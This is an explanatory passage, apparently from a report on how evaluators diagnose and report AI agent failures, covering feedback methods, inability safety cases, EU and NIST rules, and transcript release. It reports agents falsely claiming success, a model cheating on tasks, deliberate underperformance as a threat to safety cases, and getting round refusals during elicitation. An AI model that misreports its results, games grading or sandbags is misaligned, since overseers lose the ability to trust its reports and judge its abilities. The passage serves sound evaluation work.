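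The study can't show how accurate the AI reviewer was. The reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, but both papers were bad, so one that rejected everything would have done as well. In a fair test, evaluators would write the rubric from one set of expert reviews and apply it to new papers, including good ones, without revealing the experts' verdicts. It would be unreasonable to expect perfect agreement, since two NeurIPS committees given the same papers disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

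Software maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, also disagree with past decisions. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 code changes written by AI agents for three open-source projects. The agents used models from mid-2024 to late 2025, and most of the changes had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. They weren't told which changes were human-written, and they accepted only 68% of the human-written ones.

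METR used that figure to allow for inconsistent reviewing. If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score is 34 / 68 = 50%. On this basis, roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests would still not get into the project. METR's error bars leave out the uncertainty in the 68%, which comes from a small sample and has a 95% interval of about 55% to 81%. The adjusted score in this example could therefore be anywhere from 42% to 62%.

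Many of the rejections didn't depend on tacit judgement. The maintainers gave a main reason for each one, and The Decoder stressed that many of the changes didn't fix the problem. Tacit judgement probably matters more in close cases. The maintainers rated about 85% of the human-written changes as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, yet accepted only 68%, and METR attributes some of that gap to personal judgement.

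METR also warns against reading the result as a limit on what agents can do. These agents had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and tries again. An agent may need only a clear comment to fix a rejected change.

### Skills that don't combine

An agent may have every skill that a task requires and still fail to use them together. The research agents seem to have failed in this way. They proposed ideas that the experts found reasonable, ran experiments competently and obtained reviews that identified the main faults. They could also launch a fresh copy of the model that had no record of the failed approach, but they rarely used one to start over.

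But someone could say the same of any agent that passes the separate tests and fails the whole task, so the hypothesis needs a prediction that could turn out wrong.

An evaluator can measure each step with correct inputs supplied, then multiply the success rates. An agent that gets each of four steps right 90% of the time should complete the task in about 66% of runs. If it completes only 20%, the steps work less well together than separately. But the separate tests may also have been easier, for example because the agent had less text to keep track of, so the evaluator should test each step inside a restored run, with the full history in place.

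The evaluator can also vary how much help the agent gets at the point where it goes wrong. In the vending case, the evaluator could remind the agent to check the stock again before doing anything else, without giving it any new facts. If the agent then finds the goods and carries on, it had the skills but wasn't using them at the right time. If it finds the goods and still insists that the supplier cheated it, it is missing something more basic.

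A person could show the research agents which criticism in a review is the most serious, without saying how to fix it. If an agent then redesigned its study, it probably couldn't rank the criticisms by itself, but if it added another caveat instead, it probably couldn't redesign the study, whether or not it saw that the criticism was serious.

Nobody has reported these tests, but the rerun with GPT-5.6 Sol is close to the reminder test. Opus 4.8 had ignored several instructions as its runs went on, perhaps because it lost track of them. In Codex, the scaffold had GPT-5.6 Sol read its instructions on every turn and sent it a new review whenever it stopped early. GPT-5.6 Sol still ran experiments that were too small and produced nothing new, so forgetting the instructions is unlikely to be the whole explanation. This evidence is limited because the agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days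 and had little left for acting on the reviews.

### Looking inside the model

If transcripts and reruns can't separate two explanations, evaluators can sometimes do so by examining the model's internal activity. Transluce, a research organisation, published an early example in 2024. A small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. Transluce's software listed the groups of neurons that were active, and some were related to the September 11 attacks and to Bible verses. The link to Bible verses would explain the mistake, since verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. When the researchers switched such neurons off, the model gave the right answer.

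Nobody would have guessed a link to Bible verses from the model's answer alone. Switching the neurons off meant rerunning the model with one thing changed, so it needs the same controls as any other such rerun, for example switching off an equal number of unrelated neurons.

A model's internal states can help show whether it fails to combine its skills. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran et al., 2024) studied questions that join two facts, such as who is married to the performer of "Imagine". A model processes text through a fixed series of layers, and it tended to identify John Lennon in the early layers and his wife in later ones. Biran and colleagues suspected that some answers were wrong because the model identified the first person too late for the remaining layers to supply the second fact. They copied the model's internal state from a later layer back into an earlier one. For up to 66% of the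 wrong answers, at least one such copy produced the right answer, so the model evidently had both facts in many of these cases. The figure is generous, however, because it counts a question as fixed if any of many possible copies worked.

These studies looked at single short answers, and an agent's run may contain thousands of them. The probing study of failed runs found information in small models that their written answers lacked, but it examined models reading another agent's transcript, not the agent that had failed. For Vending-Bench, researchers would want to know whether the model still represents the order as delivered after the restocking fails. If so, the error message didn't correct that representation; otherwise, the failure arises between what the model represents and what it does next.

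### Recording "unexplained"

An evaluator who has to name a cause will usually find a plausible one. Before the research experiments began, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve of their collaborators what would be to blame if the agents failed. Seven said creativity and judgement, which also feature prominently in the finished analysis. This explanation may well be right, but the team acknowledges that people reading logs may more readily notice the failures they expect.

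A familiar label can also hide differences between failures. Kirgis and colleagues say both models managed their resources poorly. But Opus 4.8 settled on an approach too early and left more than half of its budget unspent, while GPT-5.6 Sol explored for too long and ran out of money. An instruction to explore more might help Opus 4.8 but would probably make GPT-5.6 Sol's problem worse.

Guesses also distort the statistics. Suppose an evaluator studies 100 failures, and reruns confirm that tools caused 40 and bad reasoning caused 20. The other 40 have no confirmed cause. If the evaluator puts those under bad reasoning because no tool seems to be at fault, bad reasoning becomes the largest category, with 60. The evidence shows only that bad reasoning caused between 20 and 60 of the failures, and a developer who saw that range might repair the tools first.

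An unexplained failure still counts as a failure in the agent's score, and a buyer who needs reliable work has reason to worry about failures that nobody understands. Calling a failure unexplained means only that the evaluator hasn't established the cause. The evaluator should list what they checked, which explanations the reruns ruled out, which ones remain and what test would distinguish between them. They should also keep the full transcript and, if possible, saved states from the run, because only someone who can rerun the old failure can find out whether a new explanation fits it. New explanations can emerge quickly. ARC Prize's account of why models failed ARC-AGI-3 looked less secure within months, after OpenAI tried a different scaffold.

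## Explaining the result to the agent

A model doesn't remember its earlier runs, so an agent that retries a failed task starts from scratch unless someone tells it what happened. If the evaluator explains too little, the agent may repeat its mistake, but explaining too much may let it pass without showing any ability.

### What to tell the agent, and where to put it

Suppose the airline agent failed because the booking tool rejected its date format. The evaluator could give it any of these messages (the wording is invented):

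| Form of feedback | Message | What the agent still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | "The attempt failed. Try again." | What went wrong and how to fix it |
| Error output | "Error 400 in cancel_booking" | Which part of the request was wrong |
| Diagnosis | "The tool rejected your date format." | Which format the tool accepts |
| Step and correction | "When you cancel, write the date as 2026-05-03." | The rest of the task |

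If the evaluator adds an explanation of the failure to the agent's next attempt, it affects only that attempt. Storing the explanation in notes can make it available for several attempts. Revising the agent's prompt applies the lesson to every task, including tasks the agent already does well. Training changes the model itself, but the usual methods reduce each run to a score and can need tens of thousands of runs.

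### From Reflexion to revised prompts

In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) had agents write notes about their own failures and read them before trying again. They tested this on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as chilling a tomato in the fridge. A simple rule marked an attempt as failed if the agent had taken more than 30 actions or had kept repeating an action that got the same response. The agent then wrote down its mistake and started over with its last three notes in view.

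Over 12 trials, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks. A control agent that started over without notes stopped improving after six or seven trials, and Shinn and colleagues put the advantage of the notes at 22 percentage points. In another of their experiments, on questions about Wikipedia articles, adding notes to a plain record of the previous attempt raised accuracy 8 points above the record alone, so the agent benefited from the explanation as well as from seeing what it had done.

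Later methods look more carefully for the cause. *AgentDebug* looks for the root error in a failed run and gives the agent corrective feedback. It reports a 26% relative improvement in success across ALFWorld, WebShop (a simulated online store) and GAIA, which would raise a 50% success rate to 63%. Retrying without feedback might account for some of the gain.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses failures to rewrite an agent's prompt. A language model reads several runs along with any text the grader produced, such as compiler errors or failed rubric items, and proposes new instructions. GEPA keeps a revision for further testing if it scores better on the same small batch of tasks. Across six tasks, GEPA beat a standard training method by 6% on average while using up to 35 times fewer runs. Agrawal and colleagues tested the final prompts on new questions, where there were no failed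 attempts to retry, so training was a more useful comparison than retrying.

### Is an explanation better than another attempt?

An agent can sometimes fix a failure just by trying again. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026), an agent retried 181 failed repairs of real Python bugs and fixed 29.8% of them without any memory of the failed attempt. Giving it the history of that attempt, a written lesson, or both made no significant difference. An interim analysis had shown a significant gain of 18.6 percentage points from the history, but the gain shrank once the remaining tasks were included. The final result doesn't rule out a moderate benefit, since the estimated gain from the written lesson was still about 7 points.

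*VRL-Bench* (2026) gave agents six attempts at web tasks and compared plain retries with three methods that learn from failure. None of the three did better in every setting. Reflexion came out ahead in four of the six settings, though some of these differences may be due to chance.

Explanations made a larger difference in *Debugging the Debuggers* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which gave an agent one more attempt at each of 257 failed tasks in software repair, business workflows and cloud services. In one condition, the agent received only the grader's feedback, and in two others it also received a summary of the failed run. In the fourth, the paper's system, PROBE, diagnosed the failure and wrote specific guidance.

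| Feedback before the second attempt | Tasks repaired | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's feedback only | 6 | 2.3% |
| Summary of the run (either of two tools) | 24 | 9.3% |
| PROBE's guidance | 56 | 21.8% |

The same model wrote the summaries and PROBE's guidance, so the difference between them can't be due to a better writer. Retries with only the grader's feedback rarely worked here, whereas plain retries fixed almost a third of the Python failures. An explanation seems most likely to help when the agent keeps failing in the same way, because it will then seldom succeed by chance.

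The content of an explanation may matter less than it appears, since any extra text can change what an agent does. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) describes controls for this effect, similar to the deliberately useless edits in a rerun. Some agents retry with feedback from a different failure of the same task, and others get the same fixed advice each time.

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026) made a similar comparison with small models that revised their own instructions. Seeing the failure itself, instead of another failure from the same category, raised one model's repair rate by 20 points. The other model's 7-point gain wasn't significant. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that revising prompts with written feedback often helps. Rong He cites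 that paper for the finding that deliberately wrong feedback works about as well.

Outside feedback can still be useful. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), models revised flawed answers with and without a user's comments. The comments raised the share of problems resolved from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. These were single answers, which are easier to revise than a long run.

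### Why correct feedback can fail

A common diagnosis such as "the agent didn't check its work" may be true but name only a symptom. Zhao and colleagues had engineers classify the failures independently. PROBE's diagnosis matched the engineers' classification in 81 of the 83 cases of insufficient checking, but the second attempt succeeded in only 21 of the 83. A check might have revealed that the work was wrong, but the agent would still have had to fix it.

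Judges also find mistakes that don't matter. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that the newest models they used as judges flagged mistakes in 18 of 20 successful runs. An agent that receives a list of such mistakes may spend its next attempt fixing harmless steps.

In other cases, the agent can't carry out the advice. Zhao and colleagues' system correctly identified 83% of the failures in which the agent left a workflow in the wrong state, but the agent repaired only 14% of them. A correction that suits one model may be useless to another. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, let a small model retry failed ALFWorld tasks with one action replaced. The small model gained 25 points less when they picked the replacement that worked best for a larger model than when they picked it using the small model's own reruns.

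Corrections can go out of date for the same reason. New versions of the small model, trained on corrections that had worked, benefited much less from a well-chosen correction than the original had. Anyone who stores advice for an agent should therefore record which version of the agent the advice was for and retest it after an update.

Sometimes the agent keeps its earlier answer after feedback. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten rounds of feedback on questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. The feedback came from a model that had the correct answer and, for some subjects, a full solution, and a filter removed the final answer. On a set of competition maths problems, the best of three Llama models reached 73.3% accuracy, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. Accuracy still levelled off below what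 the feedback should have made possible.

Jiang and colleagues attributed 63% to 100% of the remaining errors, depending on the model and subject, to what they call feedback resistance, where the model fails to use clear and accurate feedback. On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to one or two wrong options. A model that never repeated a rejected answer would solve any four-option question by its fourth attempt. Discarding earlier answers reduced the errors but didn't eliminate them. High confidence in the first answer didn't explain the problem, and the researchers found no other cause. "Resistance" may be a misleading name for some of these cases, since a model can fail to use good advice because the problem is too hard for it.

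*SCOPE* (2025) describes more than 70 cases in which agents misused a tool even though the error message listed the valid options. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found a possible reason in six small models. After a failed call and its error message appeared in the transcript, every model became more likely to write the same call again. Most of the effect came from the call itself, which the models tended to copy. Showing the agent a correct call may therefore be safer than quoting the faulty one, at least with small models.

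Before rejecting the diagnosis, the evaluator should check whether the agent followed the advice, as with an edited rerun. If the agent acted as before, the evaluator can reword the message or explicitly rule out the old answer.

Feedback can also do harm if it arrives too early. In *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026), a second model interrupted agents mid-run when it predicted they would fail. One agent immediately gave the correct Cantonese slang term for a Westerner, "Gweilo", but after three warnings it changed its answer to Chinese characters, which the grader rejected. On GAIA, the average score of that agent's model fell from 18.9% without warnings to between 8.9% and 14.5% with them. Waiting until a run has failed avoids this risk.

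### Can the agent explain its own failure?

An agent has to notice a failure before it can explain it. A 2026 forum post described 160 runs of a browser agent, 20 for each pairing of four small tasks with two models. The agent did not report failure in any of them. A separate check of the web page showed that 91 runs had ended with a false claim of success, and five others reached the step limit without a conclusion.

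With a third model, the agent sometimes logged in, correctly took the "Logout" link as evidence of success, and then clicked it. The "Login" link reappeared, and the agent cited it as proof that it had logged in.

One person ran this test on a few simple tasks, and nobody else had repeated it when the author wrote it up. The result also depended on how obvious the failure was. When the author deliberately broke the login session halfway through, one of the two models reported the failure in 18 of 20 runs. Agents do sometimes admit failure, but the test is one more reason to check the outcome itself.

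Agents that know they failed can still give the wrong reason. In one of He's experiments, a small model followed instructions that contained deliberately bad rules. One rule was to write counts in words, so the model answered "five" when the expected answer was "5". He showed the model 12 such failures with the correct answers and asked for a diagnosis and revised instructions. The model mentioned the rule in seven diagnoses, but in six of those it wrongly claimed that it hadn't followed it. None of the revisions fixed the problem.

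The model did better with a rule that told it to round results to the nearest ten. In five of six cases it recognised that it had rounded when it shouldn't have, and all five revisions worked. The sample and the model were both small, and an AI assistant classified the diagnoses, but the results still show that the same model can explain one failure correctly and another backwards.

When Jiang and colleagues gave Llama models the correct answers and had them write feedback on their own mistakes, the feedback helped more than being told only that they were wrong, but less than feedback from a stronger model. The gains in *Reflexion* are indirect evidence that agents' notes contain something useful, but a note with a wrong diagnosis can still help by prompting the agent to try something new. An agent's account of its failure is therefore a useful hypothesis, which the evaluator can test, like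 any other, by rerunning the agent.

### What the explanation gives away

A detailed explanation of a failure helps an agent fix its work, but it makes the task less useful as a test. If the evaluator reveals that the grader checks for a particular word, the agent can add that word without doing the work. Even a simple "fail" gives the agent some information, because it rules out an answer.

Hiding the answer helps, but general advice can still include details of the task. One model was told to keep its revised instructions general and not to mention the problem or its answer, but one revision still included "Answer: 11". A prompt that Agrawal and colleagues produced for finding documents contains a sample search for the population of the Madeira archipelago in 2011. The example is sensible, but it would be a large hint if the same question came up again.

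Evaluators usually hold back some tasks when they show an agent its failures. They show it failures from one set of tasks, use a second set to choose between revisions, and score the final version on a third set that played no part in the repair. One study used 180, 180 and 240 questions for the three sets.

Separate scores matter because fixing one failure can cause others. In He's first experiment, 14 of 27 revisions to a sound set of instructions fixed the question the model had seen, but the average score over all 180 questions fell by 19 points. Many revisions had dropped a line about the length and format of answers. In the second experiment, the model couldn't change that line, and revisions to sound instructions left the held-out score almost unchanged. When the instructions contained a bad rule that caused many failures, revisions raised the score by 2 to 4 points for one model.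 *STEVE* (2026) found that one round of feedback on failed cases improved a prompt, but that many rounds on hard cases made it worse, which it attributes to overfitting.

If held-out tasks use a grader whose quirks the agent has already learned, the agent will score higher on them without doing better work. Some held-out tasks should therefore use a different grader, or a person should read the results.

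### One failure, explained badly and well

Zhao and colleagues describe an agent that had to repair a simulated cloud service where users couldn't register. The web server, nginx, passed registration requests to a program called user-service. The program listened on one port (a numbered channel for network traffic), but a setting called targetPort sent the requests to another. The agent submitted its work without checking that users could register.

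An unhelpful explanation might read:

> Your solution failed because nginx could not connect to user-service. Think more carefully about the network and verify your work.

All of this is true, but the failed connection is only a symptom. An agent could respond by restarting nginx, checking that it is running and submitting again.

PROBE's guidance has to name something to revisit, an action, a way to check the result and a condition for stopping. A message on those lines might read:

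> When you submitted, registration requests still could not reach user-service. Compare targetPort in its configuration with the port the container uses, and correct it if they differ. Then send a registration request, and do not submit until it succeeds.

The agent can carry out each instruction and see whether it worked. The words "if they differ" keep the agent from changing a correct setting if the diagnosis is wrong.

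This message tells the agent where the fault is, so passing the second attempt would show only that it can make the repair. If the evaluator wants to know whether the agent can find faults, a shorter message is better:

> When you submitted, users still could not register. Send a registration request before you submit. If it fails, keep looking for the cause until a request succeeds.

To find out whether the agent has learned to check its work, the evaluator can then give it a held-out task with a different fault in another service. The lesson has carried over if the agent tests the repaired service before submitting, without being told which test to run.

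## Explaining the result to its overseers

The people who act on an evaluation usually have not read its transcripts, so they rely on an evaluator to explain why the agent failed. The decision they face determines what that explanation has to establish.

| Overseer | Decision | What the explanation must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's management | Release the agent, restrict it or repair it | Which failures have an easy fix, and whether users could make that fix themselves |
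| Outside evaluator | Endorse the developer's conclusion or repeat the tests | Whether the verdicts are right and the model had a fair chance |
| Regulator | Accept or challenge the developer's claim that the model is safe | Whether failures at dangerous tasks show a lack of ability |
| Deployer | Use the agent or not, and with how much supervision | How often the agent will fail in the deployer's own conditions, and how badly |

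Deployers need to know how serious an agent's failures are because agents with similar scores can fail very differently. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal pass^5 scores on τ-Bench Airline, but Kirgis and colleagues found that simulated customers persuaded GPT-4 Turbo to break the airline's policy about four times as often. The amount of supervision matters too. An agent that is right 90% of the time may be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on tests of 14 models.

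The Princeton researchers also found that grading errors distort measures of how well an agent predicts its own success, as well as its pass rate. If an agent is confident in a correct answer and the grader rejects it, the agent looks overconfident. When the researchers left out the τ-Bench tasks with known grading errors, almost every agent scored better at predicting its own success. A deployer who wants the agent to call a person when it is unsure could easily have rejected that plan because of the faulty tasks.

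### The inability argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For an AI model, the simplest kind is an inability argument, which claims that the model can't do the dangerous thing at all:

1. If the model could do it, the model would have passed the test.
2. The model failed the test.
3. Therefore, the model can't do it.

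The conclusion follows if both premises are true. A false fail makes the second premise untrue. Every other cause of a mistaken failure undermines the first premise, because it can make a capable model fail.

| Cause | How it defeats the argument | Evidence that would answer the objection |
|---|---|---|
| False fail | The model did pass | A person has checked the failed submissions |
| Broken task | No model could have passed | A reference solution passes on the same set-up |
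| Faulty scaffold or small budget | An attacker with a better set-up might succeed | The model still fails after a repair and with a larger budget |
| Refusal | An attacker might get round it | A version without safeguards also fails |
| Cheating scored as failure | The model might have passed honestly | The model fails honestly once the shortcut is gone |
| Deliberate underperformance | The model may have hidden its ability | Brief training on similar tasks doesn't raise the score |
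| Chance | The next run might succeed | Enough runs have failed to put a low limit on the success rate |

One mistaken verdict can defeat the argument. A single false fail among 200 runs changes the score of a product test by half a percentage point, but it reverses the result when the test is whether a model can break into a certain system at all.

The first premise also depends on the test being a good substitute for the real danger. A model may fail to complete a cyberattack by itself and still help a skilled attacker finish one sooner. The developer therefore has to argue separately that the model can't contribute in some other way, and a diagnosis of the failed runs can't show that.

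A developer can meet this standard even though there is always another prompt to try. The objections in the table are specific, so evaluators can check them one at a time. For whatever they can't check, they can leave a safety margin by treating the model as somewhat more capable than it appeared. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires such a margin and lists "under-elicitation of model evaluations", which means failing to get a model to show the best performance it can reach, among the uncertainties the margin should cover.

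Choosing the size of the margin is difficult. METR has measured how much agents improve when developers give them better tools and further training, so that evaluators can estimate what a model would score after similar work. METR describes these estimates as very approximate. It may have picked tasks on which the best GPT-4 agents had unusually large room to improve, which would make the improvement look too large.

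An inability argument can also become outdated. A developer that follows the Code must describe the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its justification, and update its report if, for example, new tools or more computing power materially change what the model can do. GPT-5.6 Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score nearly tripled after OpenAI changed two settings, which shows why this is necessary.

### A failure report on 200 runs

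Suppose an agent has to find and exploit a software flaw in each of 20 tasks, and it attempts each task ten times. A security company wants to use the agent to test its customers' systems, and the agent's developer worries that criminals could use it too. The agent passes 80 runs and fails 120, and the evaluator sorts the failures by cause.

| Cause | Runs | How the evaluator established it |
|---|---|---|
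| False fail | 13 | A person checked each submission against the instructions |
| Broken task | 6 | The system under attack was offline, so no agent could have passed |
| Refusal | 9 | The agent declined and did no further work |
| Budget cut-off | 20 | The agent was still working when it reached the token limit |
| Located error | 52 | Correcting one step rescued the run far more often than resuming without the correction |
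| Unexplained | 20 | No explanation held up when the agent ran again |

The raw pass rate is 80 / 200 = 40%. Correcting the false fails and leaving out the broken tasks gives

(80 + 13) / (200 − 6) = 93 / 194 ≈ 48%.

If the refusals and cut-offs also count as passes, the rate becomes

(93 + 9 + 20) / 194 = 122 / 194 ≈ 63%.

The 40% is useful mainly for comparing the agent with others whose scores nobody has corrected. The security company should use the 48%, because a refusal or an unfinished job is a failure for it. If it plans to pay for a larger budget, it should ask the evaluator to repeat the 20 cut-off runs with that budget. Both companies should also ask whether the evaluator checked the 80 passes, since some may be undeserved.

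The 63% is the most suitable of the three figures for the developer's decision about criminal use. Evaluators looking for dangerous capabilities have to test models "at the upper limit of their abilities", according to the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, and a criminal may get round the refusals and pay for more tokens. But the 63% rests on the assumption that all 29 of those runs would have passed. The true figure could also be higher, because counting the 20 unexplained failures as passes would raise it to 73%, and a criminal might be able to prevent some of the 52 located errors with a line in the prompt.

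Reruns can replace part of the assumption with evidence. Suppose the evaluator repeats the 29 runs with a larger budget and a version of the model that has no safeguards, and 14 of them pass. The pass rate would then be 107 / 194, or about 55%.

None of these figures can support an inability argument, because an agent that passes 40% of its runs has some of the ability. The developer could claim inability only for particular tasks. Suppose the agent failed all ten runs at each of two tasks. At the first, it refused nine times and ran out of budget once. At the second, it made an error that the evaluators located in every run. Both tasks score zero, but only the second gives any support to a claim of inability. Even there, ten failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 26%.

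The developer's management therefore needs the results for each task as well as the total. It also needs to know what the evaluator tried, including changes that made no difference, so that it can see which objections have already been tested. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, advises evaluators who refine a test to record "what was changed, why it was changed, and how the change affected results". It also warns that evaluators can fit the set-up so closely to the test that the score overstates the model's ability.

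A good report also separates causes that the evaluator confirmed with reruns from those identified only from a transcript. In the example, the evaluator confirmed the located errors with reruns but identified the cut-offs only from transcripts. The token limit certainly stopped those runs, but the agent might have failed even without it.

### What the rules require

The EU's Code is voluntary for developers of general-purpose models, and its safety and security chapter covers only the most advanced of these models. Developers can follow the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, but they can also show this in other ways, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and enforcement is due to begin a year later.

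The institute, a non-profit organisation that works on risks from AI, also reproduces the chapter's text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Several of the requirements bear directly on failed runs:

- **Elicitation.** Developers must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". They must also match the tools and scaffolding that they expect users to have.
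- **Debugging.** Evaluation teams need enough engineering support to find and fix "software bugs or model refusals which might lead to artificially lowered capability estimates".
- **Time.** At least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods.
- **Reporting.** Before releasing a model, the developer sends the EU's AI Office a report that includes all the relevant results, "how the model evaluations were scored" and "how the model was elicited".
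- **Transcripts.** The report contains "at least five, random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant model evaluation".

A sample of five transcripts can easily miss the refusals. In the example, nine of the 200 transcripts are refusals, so a random sample of five has about a 21% chance of including at least one. A regulator would need 56 transcripts to have a 95% chance of seeing one. The Code partly makes up for this, because developers must add any transcripts that matter to understanding a risk, and the AI Office can ask for a larger random sample. But an official who sees no refusals in the first five may have no reason to ask for more.

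The Code's list of contents doesn't include a breakdown of failures by cause. One could argue that developers must provide one anyway, since they have to supply any information relevant to understanding their results.

American guidance is voluntary and still in draft. In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST used *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* to invite comments on a draft meant for developers, deployers and outside evaluators. Princeton University's comment quotes the draft's advice to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results", and notes that the draft treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a second draft, released in August, for organisations that want to design assessments around their own objectives.

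The official guidance covers how to run a test in more detail than what to conclude from a failure. The document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science omits both the interpretation of results and the special problems of testing agents.

### What developers and evaluators report

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers had published about elicitation with what the Code requires. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, it lists flexible token limits in Anthropic's cyber evaluations and pass@5 results in some of its tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Those details show that the model could run for longer and make repeated attempts, but they don't explain why the remaining attempts failed. A count of failures by cause would help explain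 results like GPT-6.2 Astra's slight drop on some biology tests.

METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol comes closer to what overseers need. It gives three time horizons, which show how much the estimate depended on how METR scored the runs in which Sol cheated.

OpenAI had the right to approve that report before METR published it. The Code gives outside evaluators more independence once a model is on the market, because a developer normally "cannot delay or block publication for more than 30 business days". That limit would not have covered METR's work on Sol, because METR did it before the model's release.

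### Summaries written by models

A company's directors are unlikely to read 200 transcripts, and a language model may well write the summary they get instead. A summary can mislead them even if it contains no obvious mistake. In the example, "The agent struggled mainly with complex reasoning" would mislead them. It sounds fair because located errors are the largest group, but they make up only 43% of the failures, and some of them may have nothing to do with reasoning. The sentence also leaves out the nine refusals, which the developer's safety team most needs to know about.

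A summary also repeats any mistakes in the labels given to the runs. Kirgis and colleagues used two language models to look for flawed tasks in τ-Bench Airline, then checked every task by hand, which could catch any mistakes the models had made. The errors may be worse if the summary relies on the agent's own account, since agents sometimes claim success in runs that failed.

It helps to count the labels with an ordinary program and to require every claim to cite a particular run and step. The Princeton University researchers audited transcripts in a similar way, using a model that checked each one against rules they had fixed in advance, quoted the evidence for each violation and rated its severity. On τ-Bench, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violations across all the models, which nobody could have learned from the scores.

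Quotations help a reader catch invented claims, but they can't reveal what the model overlooked. A person still has to read a random sample of transcripts, including some that the summary doesn't mention. In its advice on cheating, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation similarly recommends AI tools that "can help scale human review processes".

### Does the explanation predict new failures?

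Overseers can also test an explanation by using it to predict the results of new runs. Someone who knows why an agent fails should be able to predict them better than someone who knows only its pass rate.

Suppose the report attributes many of the 52 located errors to the agent's habit of stopping after the first suspicious file, which makes it miss flaws that involve two files. The evaluator predicts in writing that the agent will pass new tasks whose flaw lies in one file and fail those whose flaw involves two. The agent then attempts 20 tasks of each kind and fails 5 of the one-file tasks and 16 of the two-file tasks. The prediction is right for 15 + 16 = 31 of the 40 runs. Someone who knew only that the agent fails slightly more often than it passes would predict failure every time and be right for 21.

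The prediction may have succeeded for the wrong reason. Tasks with two files are probably longer, so the agent may have run out of budget. The evaluator has to read the 16 failed runs to see whether the agent stopped after the first file. Better still, the evaluator can include tasks for which the two explanations imply different results, such as long tasks with a flaw in only one file.

The same method can test a summary. The evaluator gives one group the summary and another only the pass rate, then shows both the new tasks and asks them to predict the results. If the first group does no better, the summary hasn't helped them understand the failures, however convincing they found it. A summary such as "The agent lacks judgement" would probably fail this test, because it can account for any failure afterwards but doesn't help anyone predict the next one.

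### Releasing the transcripts

Kirgis and colleagues argue that developers should release the transcripts of their evaluations by default, because the public otherwise has to "trust benchmark results without evidence". The organisers of some benchmarks, including SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, have begun to publish transcripts alongside the scores. Outsiders can use these transcripts to find errors that the organisers missed. The audit of computer-use benchmarks, for example, relied entirely on published runs.

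The main objections to publishing transcripts are contamination, privacy and trade secrets. A transcript shows the task and often its solution, so a model trained on it may later pass without having the ability being tested. Publishing only the failed runs wouldn't prevent this, because the 13 false fails in the example contain correct solutions. Transcripts may also include personal data, or prompts and tools that a competitor could copy. In a test of hacking skills, they may include a working attack.

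Kirgis and colleagues propose removing identifying details and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the rest. Removal works well for names and passwords but does little against contamination, because evaluators can't check a deleted solution. Organisers could keep transcripts that contain solutions private until they retire the task. Kirgis and colleagues also suggest a public register of each benchmark's known faults, which would let other evaluators benefit from an audit without seeing the transcripts behind it.

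These concerns are good reasons not to publish everything, but they are much weaker reasons to withhold transcripts from a regulator or an evaluator bound to secrecy. The EU's Code already distinguishes between the public and the AI Office, which receives a developer's report without redactions unless national security law requires them. Under the Code, some outside evaluators also get access to a released model's reasoning, where it is available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards.

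Outside evaluators should be able to search all the transcripts rather than only read a selection. In the example, a search for common refusal phrases would probably find most of the nine refusals within minutes, and the evaluator could then read those runs in full.
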